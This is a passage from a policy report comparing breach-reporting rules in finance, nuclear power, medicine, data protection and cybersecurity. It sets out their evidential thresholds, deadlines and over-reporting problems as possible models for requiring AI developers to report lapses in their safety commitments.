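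Firms must also send FINRA statistics and summaries of all written customer complaints by the 15th day of the month after each quarter. They generally classify a complaint by what the customer alleged, not by what the firm later found. A complaint counts even if the customer withdrew it the same day. FINRA can therefore see complaints about a firm increasing before the firm has concluded that anything is wrong.

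This combination makes a high threshold for expedited reports less dangerous. An equivalent for AI developers would be a quarterly count of suspected breaches raised by staff, classified by what the employee alleged. Anthropic already gives its board a quarterly update on such reports, so it would not need a new process to produce the numbers. But customers have their own reasons to complain about a broker, whereas counts of staff suspicions would depend on employees noticing lapses and feeling safe enough to report them.

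### Suspicion of a customer

Financial firms must report possible crimes by customers at a lower threshold than FINRA's. Under US rules, a bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect, for example, that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank has 30 calendar days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. If the matter is urgent, such as a continuing money-laundering scheme, the bank must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

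The 30-day deadline for reporting suspicious activity runs from "detection". The manual that American bank examiners use defines this as the point when a bank, during its review or for some other reason, knows or has reason to suspect that the activity is reportable, not when software flags a transaction for review. A bank with a long queue of unread alerts can therefore be slow without missing its deadline, although examiners expect it to review alerts promptly. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, and the banking regulators published new guidance on these reports in October 2025 but said that it did not change the underlying requirements.

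In the UK, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 requires staff at banks and other regulated firms to report if they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that someone is laundering money. They must report as soon as practicable, but the Act doesn't set a fixed number of days.

In *R v Da Silva*, a 2006 money laundering case, the Court of Appeal held that a person suspects something if they think there is a possibility, "more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the suspicion doesn't have to be firmly grounded in specific facts. This test depends on what the person actually thought. Parliament added reasonable grounds for suspicion, so staff in regulated firms can also break the law by failing to report something they didn't suspect but should have.

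Lawmakers can ask for so little evidence partly because a bank sees only some of what its customer does. An odd payment may mean nothing to one bank but complete a pattern for investigators who hold reports from several others. The bank also can't question the customer freely, because revealing that it has made a report can be a crime. It usually has little to gain from further checks, which could also give a launderer time to move the money.

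These reasons apply less well to a developer's own breaches. The developer holds nearly all the evidence and can question its staff, rerun its tests and read its logs, so a short investigation may establish whether a breach occurred. Reporting also exposes the developer to a penalty, whereas a bank usually doesn't risk one by reporting a customer. The argument about patterns still has some force, since a regulator could notice that several developers' test environments were failing in similar ways. But the *Da Silva* threshold would bring in a great many doubtful cases, as it has for banks.

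### The SEC: when the company finds the incident material

The SEC (2023) requires listed companies in the United States to tell investors about material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the document companies file to announce important events. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company has four business days to file.

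The four days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, not from the incident or its discovery, according to an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. A company that discovers an intrusion on 1 June and decides on Monday 22 June that it is material must file by Friday 26 June. Taking another month to decide would delay the deadline by a month.

To prevent this, the SEC requires companies to make the decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. It first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" (Debevoise, 2023), but softened the wording after companies commented. The SEC would consider it unreasonable, for example, to postpone a board committee's meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene, or to lengthen internal deadlines for assessing incidents in order to put off disclosure. Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts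 Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure* adds that a company can't simply wait for its investigation to end.

The SEC refused to create a safe harbour for the timing of these decisions. But according to another JD Supra article, it said that following normal internal practices and disclosure controls would be enough to show good faith. A company whose normal practices are slow can therefore still show good faith, provided it doesn't slow them down for a particular incident.

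The threshold is high because the report goes straight to the public. A false alarm can move a company's share price and mislead the investors the rule is meant to protect. In May 2024, the head of the SEC division responsible for company filings told companies not to use Item 1.05 for undecided or immaterial cases, after several had filed before deciding whether their incidents were material, according to Wyrick Robbins' *Living in a Material World*. Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had used the item, only seven of which had identified a material impact in their first filing. A confidential report to a regulator carries less of this risk, which is one reason the FCA can ask for much earlier notice.

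A materiality test also works poorly when evidence of harm is missing. In the case of the lapsed control, the developer never learns whether anyone copied the weights. Under a rule like Item 1.05, it could reasonably say that it had no material incident to disclose, even though it has known since day 1 that its control failed. British firms must report some failures of this kind because the failure itself matters, whether or not it caused harm.

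Five banking and securities trade associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05, the four-day requirement, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). On 10 April 2026 they again asked the SEC to rescind the item or narrow it significantly (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, is reviewing company disclosure generally, and National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* lists cybersecurity as a possible topic. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* (September 2026) treats the four-day requirement as still in force. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, published on 23 November 2026, describes the review as still under way and mentions no change to Item 1.05.

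### The same breach under six rules

These choices matter a lot in the invented case of the crossed threshold. The threshold is half of the hacking challenges, and the model solves 11 of 20 on day 1, 52 of 100 on day 10 and 232 of 400 on day 40.

If the developer had no prior view about the model's true success rate, the first result would imply a probability of about 67% that the rate was above half. The second result taken alone would imply about 65%, because the larger sample gave a rate closer to half. The third would imply more than 99%. The developer therefore has a reasonable suspicion from day 1, and arguably a reasonable belief, since a breach is already more likely than not. But it can't confidently conclude that it broke its promise until day 40. The choice of threshold therefore makes a difference of 39 days here, compared with one day for Anthropic's intrusions.

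The last column of the table shows how each rule would apply to this case if it covered AI developers and the breach passed the seriousness filter. For the two rules on suspicious activity, the developer's breach is treated like a customer's suspected crime. The entry for Item 1.05 is based on the developer deciding on day 40 that the breach is material.

| Rule | Evidential threshold | Seriousness filter | Clock start and deadline | Report due in the crossed-threshold case |
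|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK: FCA, SUP 15.3** | Information reasonably suggests that a breach may have occurred | "Significant" for breaches of FCA rules; none for some statutory breaches | Immediately on becoming aware or having the information | Day 1 |
| **Australia: ASIC, reportable situations** | Reasonable grounds to believe, which the firm knows of or is reckless about | "Significant", with some breaches significant by law | 30 days from that knowledge or recklessness; investigations reportable on their 31st day, with 30 more days to report | Day 31; if the developer disputes that it had reasonable grounds, day 61 for a report on the investigation |
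| **US: FINRA, Rule 4530(b)** | Firm has concluded, or should have concluded, that a violation occurred | For the firm's own violations, widespread impact or a material failure of systems, policies or practices | 30 days from that conclusion | Day 70 |
| **US: suspicious activity reports by banks** | Knows, suspects or has reason to suspect | Usually $5,000 or more | 30 days from first detecting facts that may justify a report; up to 60 if there is no known suspect | Day 31 |
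| **UK: suspicious activity reports** | Knows, suspects (a "more than fanciful" possibility) or has reasonable grounds to | No minimum amount | As soon as practicable | Day 1 or soon after |
| **US: SEC, Form 8-K Item 1.05** | Company has decided that the incident is material | Important to a reasonable investor | Four business days from that decision, which the company must make without unreasonable delay | Day 44 to 46, depending on weekends |

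## How do nuclear, medical, data protection and cybersecurity regulators set them?

American nuclear rules, like some financial rules, require companies to report safety failures that have harmed nobody. A reactor operator has eight hours to telephone the regulator if it finds that a safety system might not have worked when needed. A company that supplies reactor parts has 60 days to decide whether a fault is dangerous, and if it can't decide by then, it must tell the regulator that it is still investigating. Medical regulators want urgent reports of problems that are both serious and unexpected, and routine reports of the rest. Data protection and cybersecurity laws set deadlines of one to three days, which generally start only once the company is fairly sure that someone has compromised its data or systems.

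### Telephone calls from nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. Each plant's licence includes Technical Specifications, which cover matters such as which safety equipment must be working and how often staff must test it. The operator drafts them and the NRC approves them, so they are a little like a safety framework that a regulator has approved.

An operator that declares an emergency must call the NRC immediately after notifying state and local authorities, and no later than one hour after the declaration. The same rule, 10 CFR 50.72, sets separate deadlines for less serious events (eCFR, *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, 2026).

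| Deadline | Main events the operator must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator deliberately departs from its Technical Specifications, which the rules allow when safety urgently requires it |
| 4 hours | The operator starts a shutdown that the specifications require; emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or should have; the protection system trips while the reactor is running; the operator plans a news release about a safety matter |
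| 8 hours | The plant is seriously degraded; a fault or error could have prevented a safety system from doing its job; a contaminated person goes to hospital; the plant loses much of its ability to assess an emergency or call for help |

The one-hour deadline applies when an operator has knowingly broken its own rules, even for a good reason. The deadline can be short because the operator already knows what it did and has nothing to investigate. An AI developer that deliberately set aside a promised safeguard would be in the same position.

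The eight-hour rule on safety systems is more useful for accidental breaches, because it covers what could have happened. It applies only if the problem still exists when the operator discovers it, and it excludes the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was working. In the hypothetical case of the lapsed control, the approval step was still off when the audit found the lapse, and part of the logging was off too. If a similar rule applied to AI developers, the company would probably have to call on day 1, whether or not anyone had copied the weights.

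In the first call, the operator has to report little more than the type of event. While the event continues, it must immediately report any worsening, the results of its evaluations, how well its countermeasures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". That last requirement would have suited Anthropic's intrusions, since the company's first explanation of them didn't hold up.

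The deadlines generally run from when the event occurs, which is stricter than any of the financial rules. This is practical because staff watch the control room day and night and are unlikely to miss a reactor shutting down. The rule also covers problems that the operator discovers up to three years after they occur, and for those the deadline can only sensibly run from discovery. Most breaches of a safety framework would also be discovered after the fact, because a skipped test doesn't trigger an alarm.

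According to an NRC training text, the NRC requires immediate reports when it may have to act at once to protect the public, or when it needs accurate information because the public is worried. It has staff ready to take these calls at any hour. An AI regulator that reads reports only on weekdays would gain much less from an eight-hour deadline.

### The written report

The operator must also send a written report within 60 days of discovering an event, under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.73. That rule covers most of the events that require a call and some that don't, such as faults that could have disabled a safety system but ended before anyone found them.

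It also covers breaches of the plant's own specifications. The operator must report any operation or condition that they prohibited, and nobody has to have been hurt or even endangered. eCFR's *Licensee event report system* (2026) gives three exceptions:

- The specification was purely administrative.
- The operator merely ran a test late, and the equipment passed.
- The operator had already revised the specification before it discovered the event, so that the condition was no longer prohibited.

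The exception for late tests would cover the evaluations that Anthropic finished three days late in 2024, provided the results raised no concern. It would also cover the invented case of the missed evaluation, if skipping a test before release counts as running it late. In that case, the developer has run the tests by day 40 and the model has scored well below the threshold. The report would otherwise be due on day 61, so the exception gives the developer a reason to run the missing tests quickly. If the model had failed them, the developer would have to report both the breach and the bad result.

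The exception for revised specifications would be riskier to copy. A nuclear operator needs the NRC's approval to change its specifications, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its framework whenever it likes. A developer that suspected it had broken a commitment could relax the commitment before looking for breaches. But the exception wouldn't have excused Anthropic in 2024, because the company already knew about the late evaluations when it lengthened the interval.

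The written report must be clear enough for a reader who knows reactors but not that particular plant. It has to describe what happened and when, the cause of each failure if known, how staff discovered it, the safety consequences, how the operator will prevent a repeat, and any similar events at the plant that the operator knows about. The operator therefore has to explain the breach and how long it went unnoticed. SB 53 doesn't require that explanation even for a critical safety incident.

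### Does the NRC need so many calls?

The NRC has loosened these deadlines before. In 1999 its staff were proposing to extend some of them from four hours to eight and from 30 days to 60, according to the Federal Register (2003). In 2018 the industry's trade association asked the NRC to abolish all required calls about non-emergency events.

NRC staff agreed to about half of this. In *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, Furstenau (2024) asked the commissioners to abolish six kinds of call, including the one about faults that could have disabled a safety system. He argued that the events were unimportant to safety, needed no prompt action from the NRC, or would come to its attention in other ways. The NRC has inspectors stationed at each plant, and the operator would still have to send the written report for many of these events.

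Staff estimated that the change would save the NRC and the industry a net $3.7 million to $4.7 million over the lifetime of the rule, which is very little for an industry with more than 90 reactors. But the public would have lost prompt notice of these events, because the NRC normally posts each call on its website by the next business day.

One staff member formally objected that the proposal would reduce openness and shift the work of reporting to the inspectors. Another suggested keeping several of the calls but giving operators more than eight hours to make them. The regulations still required all six calls in July 2026.

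The NRC's tiers of one, four and eight hours may not last. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its rules on reactor licensing and oversight, which *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) describes as an attempt to remove outdated requirements. This is probably the rule that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists for completion by 31 March 2027. A separate proposal from June would cut some reports and extend some deadlines for companies that handle nuclear materials, according to Power Magazine. However, the rules for advanced reactors that the NRC finalised in March 2026 keep the same tiers (eCFR).

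The argument for fewer calls depends on the inspectors and the written reports. AI regulators have no inspectors inside developers' offices, and no American state requires a written report on a breach within 60 days, so an AI regulator that dropped the urgent notice might not learn of a breach.

### A time limit on deciding

Companies that design and supply reactor parts may find that a valve departs from its specification without knowing whether this affects safety. eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (2026), the text of 10 CFR Part 21, gives them a fixed time to find out. Part 21 also applies to plant operators, but they can satisfy it by reporting under the other two rules.

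The process starts when a company discovers a deviation from technical requirements, or a failure to comply with NRC rules, that might be linked to a substantial safety hazard. The NRC defines such a hazard as the loss of a safety function to the point where the public has much less protection. Suppose the company makes its discovery on 1 March 2026:

1. It must evaluate the problem as soon as practicable, and by 30 April at the latest (60 days).
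2. If it can't finish by then, it must send the NRC a written interim report, also by 30 April. The report should describe the problem and give a date for the end of the evaluation.
3. If it does finish on 30 April and finds a reportable problem, it must inform a director or responsible officer by 7 May (five working days).
4. The officer must notify the NRC by fax or telephone by 9 May (two days), and in writing by 6 June (30 days from being informed).

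The company can therefore keep investigating after 30 April, but it must disclose the investigation by that date. Australian financial firms face almost the same limit.

The written report at the end must cover the hazard, the number and location of the faulty parts, the date the company got the information, and what it is doing to correct the fault. It must also include any advice the company has given its customers.

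The NRC's test of seriousness also works well for failures that cause no harm. A company has to ask whether the problem could create a substantial safety hazard "were it to remain uncorrected", even if it has already fixed the problem. In the invented case of the lapsed control, engineers restored the approval step within hours, but the company would still have to consider what could have happened if they hadn't. It could answer that question without ever learning whether someone had copied the weights.

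In the crossed-threshold case, the developer finishes testing on day 40. If it had recorded the problem on day 1, it would have to tell an officer by about day 47 and the regulator by day 49. If it had wanted to keep testing, it would have had to send the regulator an interim report on day 61. In the missed-evaluation case, the late tests were reassuring, so the developer probably wouldn't have to report, though it would have to keep its evaluation for five years and let the NRC inspect it.

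A company can gain time under Part 21 in two ways. First, Part 21 defines discovery as completing the document that first identifies the problem, so a company that is slow to complete the document starts its 60 days late. A drafter could avoid this by starting the period when any employee learns of the problem. Second, Part 21 sets no limit on the completion date a company gives in its interim report, though by then the NRC will know about the problem and can demand more information.

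Part 21 makes individuals responsible as well as companies. A director or responsible officer who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can face a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes. This addresses the failure at Bank of Scotland, where nobody had the job of asking whether the regulator should be told. According to eCFR, the NRC's 2026 rules for advanced reactors keep the 60-day evaluation and the interim report, so the NRC evidently still finds the process workable.

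### Medicine: urgent and routine reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets a low threshold of evidence for medical device manufacturers. Under Part 803 of its regulations, a manufacturer must report when it has information that "reasonably suggests" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury.

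The manufacturer must report within 30 calendar days of any employee learning of the event, so it can't delay the deadline by keeping the news from the people who file reports. If the event requires remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, the manufacturer has five working days. That period starts when a manager, or someone whose job includes handling such reports, realises that action is needed. A junior technician can recognise an injury but may not be able to judge whether a nationwide recall is needed.

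The report describes the patient, the event, the device and any remedial action. If information is missing, the manufacturer must explain what is missing and why, then submit it in a supplement within 30 days of obtaining it. Filing a report is not an admission that the device was at fault.

For drugs already on the market, the FDA gives manufacturers 15 calendar days to report an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected (not already listed on the drug's label). Serious events include death, a threat to life, a stay in hospital and lasting disability. The manufacturer must then investigate promptly and report new information within another 15 days. If a patient or doctor reports such an event on their own initiative, the manufacturer must report it to the FDA even if it doesn't believe the drug was the cause.

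Everything else goes into a periodic report, due every quarter for the first three years after approval and every year after that. It covers serious events that the label already lists and unexpected events that weren't serious. The manufacturer must also analyse the 15-day reports from the same period and describe what it has done in response, such as changing the label. The FDA therefore learns of a single alarming case without waiting three months, and can later see whether it belongs to a pattern.

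OpenAI could have applied this distinction to the German wiki, which it kept quiet about partly because it had already reported similar behaviour. In the drug system, having already reported similar behaviour would be a reason to move a case from the urgent stream to the periodic one, but the manufacturer would still have to report it.

The threshold can be low because each manufacturer sees only scattered cases, while the FDA can compare them. Banks' reports on their customers can have a low threshold for much the same reason. One patient's heart attack proves little about a drug, but forty heart attacks might show that the drug is causing them. The drawback is the volume of reports, which doctors running drug trials have complained about for years.

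*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, includes adverse event reporting, a practice already used in medicine, among its eight principles for AI policy. This reporting was meant mainly to show what harm AI does after release. A system limited to that purpose would miss a skipped evaluation that caused no harm, just as the FDA's drug reports would miss a manufacturer that skipped a laboratory test without harming patients.

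### Data protection: when is a company aware?

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must notify its national data protection authority of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If it takes longer, it must explain why. A breach here is a security failure in which personal data is lost, destroyed, altered or exposed, not a broken commitment.

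Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, an organisation is aware of a breach when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, it may investigate for a short period before the 72 hours start. The board expects it to begin at once and work quickly but sets no fixed limit on this check, so an organisation can gain time that Part 21 wouldn't allow.

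The board ties the deadline to what the organisation can establish, as its example of a lost USB stick shows. If someone loses a stick with unencrypted personal data on it, the organisation may never find out whether a stranger read the files. It is still aware of the breach as soon as it realises the stick is gone, because it has certainly lost the data.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must notify the authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. This places the burden on the organisation, which should report if in doubt. The European Commission has proposed loosening both this threshold and the deadline.

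The notice must describe the breach, including the approximate number of people and records affected where possible. It must also give a contact, the likely consequences, and the measures the organisation has taken or proposes. An organisation that doesn't yet have all this information may provide it in phases. Organisations must keep a record of every breach, including those they decide not to report, so the authority can check their decisions later.

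### Cybersecurity: a warning first and details later

The EU's NIS2 directive, which applies to important organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital services, has the clearest stages of any of these rules. When an organisation becomes aware of a significant incident, it must report to its national cybersecurity authority or response team three times:

| Stage | Deadline | Content |
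|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours from awareness | Whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether the incident could affect other countries |
| Incident notification | 72 hours from awareness | An update, a first assessment of severity and impact, and technical signs of the intrusion where available |
| Final report | One month after the incident notification | A detailed description, the likely root cause, the countermeasures, and any effects in other countries |

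If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month after dealing with the incident. The authority may ask for updates in between.

An organisation can answer the early warning's two questions without knowing what caused the incident. In return for the warning, the response team should reply within 24 hours where possible and offer advice if the organisation wants it. The team can do this only because it has people who can help during an attack.

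An incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe disruption or considerable damage. For some digital companies, such as cloud providers, the Commission has also set numerical thresholds, including a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. These companies must also treat repeated small incidents as one significant incident if they happened at least twice in six months, seem to have the same root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. Schwab and colleagues noted that AI law lacked this kind of provision.

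In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) sets a single 72-hour deadline for reporting a covered incident, counted from when the company "reasonably believes" it has occurred. New York and Illinois will apply the same "reasonably believes" test to AI developers. The first report covers the affected systems, the estimated dates, the effect on operations, the weaknesses the attackers exploited and anything known about who they were. The company must send updates whenever it learns something substantially new, until it has resolved the incident. A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours.

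CIRCIA's duties begin only when a final rule from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for finishing it from October 2025 to May 2026. Congress wrote the 72 hours into the statute and barred CISA from requiring reports any sooner. In its proposal, CISA expected that companies would usually need only hours of preliminary analysis to reach a reasonable belief.

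Nuclear plants have separate rules for cyberattacks. They must call the NRC within one hour of discovering an attack that has damaged safety or security functions, according to Syfert's *Cyber security event notifications*. They have eight hours to report information about behaviour that may indicate a planned attack. But when the plant's own security programme has weaknesses or failures, the operator records them internally within 24 hours instead of calling the NRC, according to FindLaw.

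### Do short deadlines go with low thresholds?

It is tempting to think that a regulator in a hurry must accept suspicion as enough. These rules mostly work differently.

| Rule | How sure the company must be | Deadline for the first notice | Does it cover a failure that harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, 50.72 | A listed event has occurred | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Yes, if a safety system could have failed |
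| Nuclear suppliers, Part 21 | Information reasonably indicates a defect or failure to comply | 2 days after an officer learns of it; interim report on day 60 of an evaluation | Yes, if it could create a substantial hazard |
| Medical devices | Information reasonably suggests a reportable event | 5 working days or 30 days | Yes, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure |
| Marketed drugs | An adverse event has followed use of the drug; the cause may be uncertain | 15 days, or the next periodic report | No |
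| GDPR | Reasonable certainty that personal data was compromised | 72 hours | Yes, if the compromise creates a risk to people |
| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24 hours | Yes, if the incident could cause severe disruption or damage |
| CIRCIA | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours | Generally no; the incident must have a substantial effect |

The shortest deadlines mostly start once the company is fairly sure that something has happened, though it may still be unsure of the cause, scale and consequences. The FDA requires reports on much weaker evidence that a product was responsible, but it usually gives manufacturers 15 or 30 days. The nuclear rule on possible attack planning is an exception. It requires plants to report suspicions within eight hours, because a quick warning could help other plants that the same attackers might be watching.

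Rules with deadlines of hours or a few days also require only a short first notice, sent to a recipient who can respond quickly. These deadlines work best when the event is easy to recognise. When the company has to judge whether a fault could be dangerous, as under Part 21, the NRC allows weeks but sets a date by which the company must tell it something. A breach of a safety framework may be easy to recognise, like the lapsed control, which was obvious on day 1, or may require judgement, like the missed evaluation, which lawyers had to review.

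Copying a cybersecurity law would therefore leave a large gap in reporting. The developer with the lapsed control has no evidence that an intruder got in, so rules like the GDPR, NIS2 and CIRCIA would probably require no notice, however short their deadlines. A rule modelled on 50.72 would require notice within eight hours, because the failure of the protection would itself trigger the duty to report.

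## What happens when firms report too much?

If a rule requires reports on weak evidence or about trivial failures, the regulator may receive so many that it overlooks the serious ones. This has happened with banks' reports on their customers and drug companies' reports from clinical trials, partly because of defensive reporting, in which firms report doubtful or trivial matters to avoid a penalty for not reporting. Several regulators have since narrowed their rules. But firms in the same industries have also withheld serious cases, and the AI incidents of 2026 involved far more underreporting than overreporting.

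### How a higher fine can hide more crime

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts modelled how penalties for failing to report can make reports useless. In his model, a bank monitors its customers' transactions and sees signs of money laundering that the state can't see. Its reports are too short to convey how strongly it suspects a transaction. The state learns only whether the bank has reported the transaction, and uses that to decide how hard to investigate.

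The state fines the bank if it prosecutes a case of laundering that the bank didn't report. The bank pays no fine for reporting an innocent customer. When a transaction looks innocent, the bank will therefore stay silent only if the expected fine is no more than the cost of a report:

*chance that it is laundering × chance that the state investigates it anyway × fine ≤ cost of a report*

As the fine rises, the bank reports transactions that are less and less suspicious. Eventually it reports every transaction, and the state can no longer tell which ones the bank found suspicious.

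Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transactions, of which 100 are laundering, and its monitoring correctly classifies 90% of the laundering and 90% of the innocent transactions. It will flag 180 transactions as suspicious, 90 of them laundering and 90 innocent, and miss 10 cases of laundering among the other 820. Each report costs the bank $100, and the state carries out 100 investigations in total.

If the bank reports only the 180 suspicious transactions, the state's best choice in the model is to investigate 90 of them and 10 of the rest. Half of the reported transactions are laundering, so the state finds about 45 cases. If the bank reports everything, the state has to choose its 100 investigations at random and finds only 10 cases.

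Whether the bank reports a transaction that looks innocent depends on the fine. Such a transaction has a 1.2% chance of being laundering and, if the bank doesn't report it, a 1.2% chance of being investigated. With a fine of $500,000, not reporting it costs the bank about $74 on average, which is less than the $100 cost of a report. With a fine of $1 million, not reporting it costs about $149, so the bank reports every transaction.

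| Fine | What the bank does | Reports | Laundering cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Doesn't monitor or report | 0 | 10 |
| $500,000 | Reports what looks suspicious | 180 | About 45 |
| $1 million | Reports everything | 1,000 | 10 |

Doubling the fine therefore cuts the number of cases found by more than three-quarters. The state does no better than it would with no fine, and the bank has paid for monitoring and 1,000 reports.

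The state can't always solve this by choosing a moderate fine. The fine must be high enough to make the bank pay for monitoring, but low enough that the bank doesn't report everything. Takáts shows that such a fine exists only if monitoring is cheap enough relative to reporting:

*m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)*

Here *m* is the cost of monitoring a transaction, *c* the cost of a report, α the share of transactions that are laundering, and δ the accuracy of monitoring. In the example, monitoring can cost up to 7.2 times as much as a report, or $720. If software cut the cost of a report to $5, the limit would fall to $36. If monitoring then cost $50, it would exceed the limit, and any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything.

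Takáts therefore suggests charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would raise the cost of a report to $150, just above the $149 expected cost of not reporting, and the bank would go back to reporting only suspicious transactions. He also recommends lower fines, or a period without fines for banks that have reported well. He argues that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the state will then investigate more and the bank will already be more likely to be caught.

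His evidence from the United States fits the model but doesn't prove it. Fines and reports both rose steeply between 1996 and 2004, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. Other penalties had been rising, but the Treasury's FinCEN didn't start fining banks for failing to file reports until 2002, three years after prosecutions peaked. Prosecutors may also have changed their priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

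Italian data suggest that pressure on banks can work. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks' reporting before and after inspections. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities then took some action, and the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which stronger incentives help until they become excessive. Given the Italian results, a regulator shouldn't assume that more reports mean worse ones.

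### How useful are banks' reports?

American financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The 2025 total works out to about 19,000 reports per working day.

The Bank Policy Institute surveyed 19 of its member banks for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept records, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of reports, which is the most quoted figure on the reports' usefulness. The institute advocates for leading American banks, which bear much of the cost of the reporting rules and would benefit from looser ones.

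The 4% figure is the median across banks that recorded follow-up inquiries, not the share of all 640,000 reports. The Bank Policy Institute later dropped this qualification and wrote that only about 4% of "those SARs" had led to any follow-up. Investigators can also use a report without contacting the bank that filed it, and the bank can't count those uses.

FinCEN's figures, which measure usefulness from the investigators' side, look much better. A report under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires these filings, started 11.7% of the investigations that the criminal branch of the US tax authority opened in 2025. About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. At least one filing under the Act named the main suspect in 88.6% of the cases the branch opened. These figures count investigations rather than reports, so most reports could still contribute to no investigation.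 A filing that named a suspect also may not have helped the case.

FinCEN reports that 90% of users who answered its survey found new leads in the data. But it warns that the response rate was low and that it hadn't checked whether those who didn't answer held different views. FinCEN also has an interest in showing that the reports it collects are useful.

Better figures may not exist. Law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that FinCEN make its surveys more reliable and that the Justice Department work with other agencies to collect data on what investigations achieve. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by recording from the start what it did with each report.

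A report that nobody reads on arrival can still help years later, when its subject comes under investigation for something else. Investigators and other authorised users searched FinCEN's database almost 64 million times in 2025. Takáts's model leaves out this later use, because the state in his model uses a report only to decide whether to investigate the reported transaction. An archive of minor breaches could also help an AI regulator, for example by showing that a developer's test environments had leaked before.

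Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, whether or not they seem suspicious. Law enforcement accessed only about 5.4% of these reports between 2014 and 2023, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Treasury set the $10,000 limit in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. The GAO calculated that adjusting it would have raised the limit to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90% each year since 2014.

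Raising a financial limit has much less effect on reports that depend on suspicion than on cash reports. Doubling the limits for both kinds of report would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%, according to a FinCEN analysis cited by the GAO.

### Did British banks report more than the law required?

British firms filed 463,938 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2018, up 9.6% on the year before. The Law Commission (2019), which advises on law reform in England and Wales, reviewed the system and identified four reasons for poor reports: the law requires a report on very little suspicion, individual employees can be prosecuted, the duties are confusing, and many people don't understand what counts as suspicion.

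The commission focused on about 22,600 reports in which a firm asked permission to go ahead with a transaction. Permission protects the firm's staff from prosecution for money laundering, so they have a strong reason to ask even if they have little to report. These requests also burden officials, because they have seven working days to refuse. In February 2019 officials received 4,000 requests, twice as many as in February 2018, and the National Crime Agency called the increase unsustainable.

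The commission then examined 536 of these requests and 100 ordinary reports (Simmons & Simmons, *Suspicious Activity Reports*). It found that 15% of the reports it sampled didn't meet even the low legal test of suspicion (Mondaq, *UK money laundering and the future of SARs*), and only 52.4% gave reasonable grounds for suspicion (Ropes & Gray, *Law Commission proposes reforms to the SARs regime*, 2019).

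These results suggest that the law itself caused most of the excess. About 85% of the reports met the legal test, so a firm that followed the law would still have sent them. If Parliament had required reasonable grounds, nearly half of the reports would not have met that test, although some firms might have had better grounds than they wrote down. The sample was mostly requests for permission, where the incentive to report defensively is greatest, so it may exaggerate the problem in ordinary reports.

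Two former senior detectives and the criminologist Michael Levi warned the Law Commission against concluding that the system was failing. They argued that some reports had produced excellent results, but that investigators hadn't told the agency or the banks. The commission also cites an international evaluation that found reports contributed to about 7,900 money laundering investigations and 1,400 convictions a year. Even if every investigation used a different report, that would be less than 2% of the reports filed, but 1,400 convictions a year is a substantial result for a system that people often describe as swamped.

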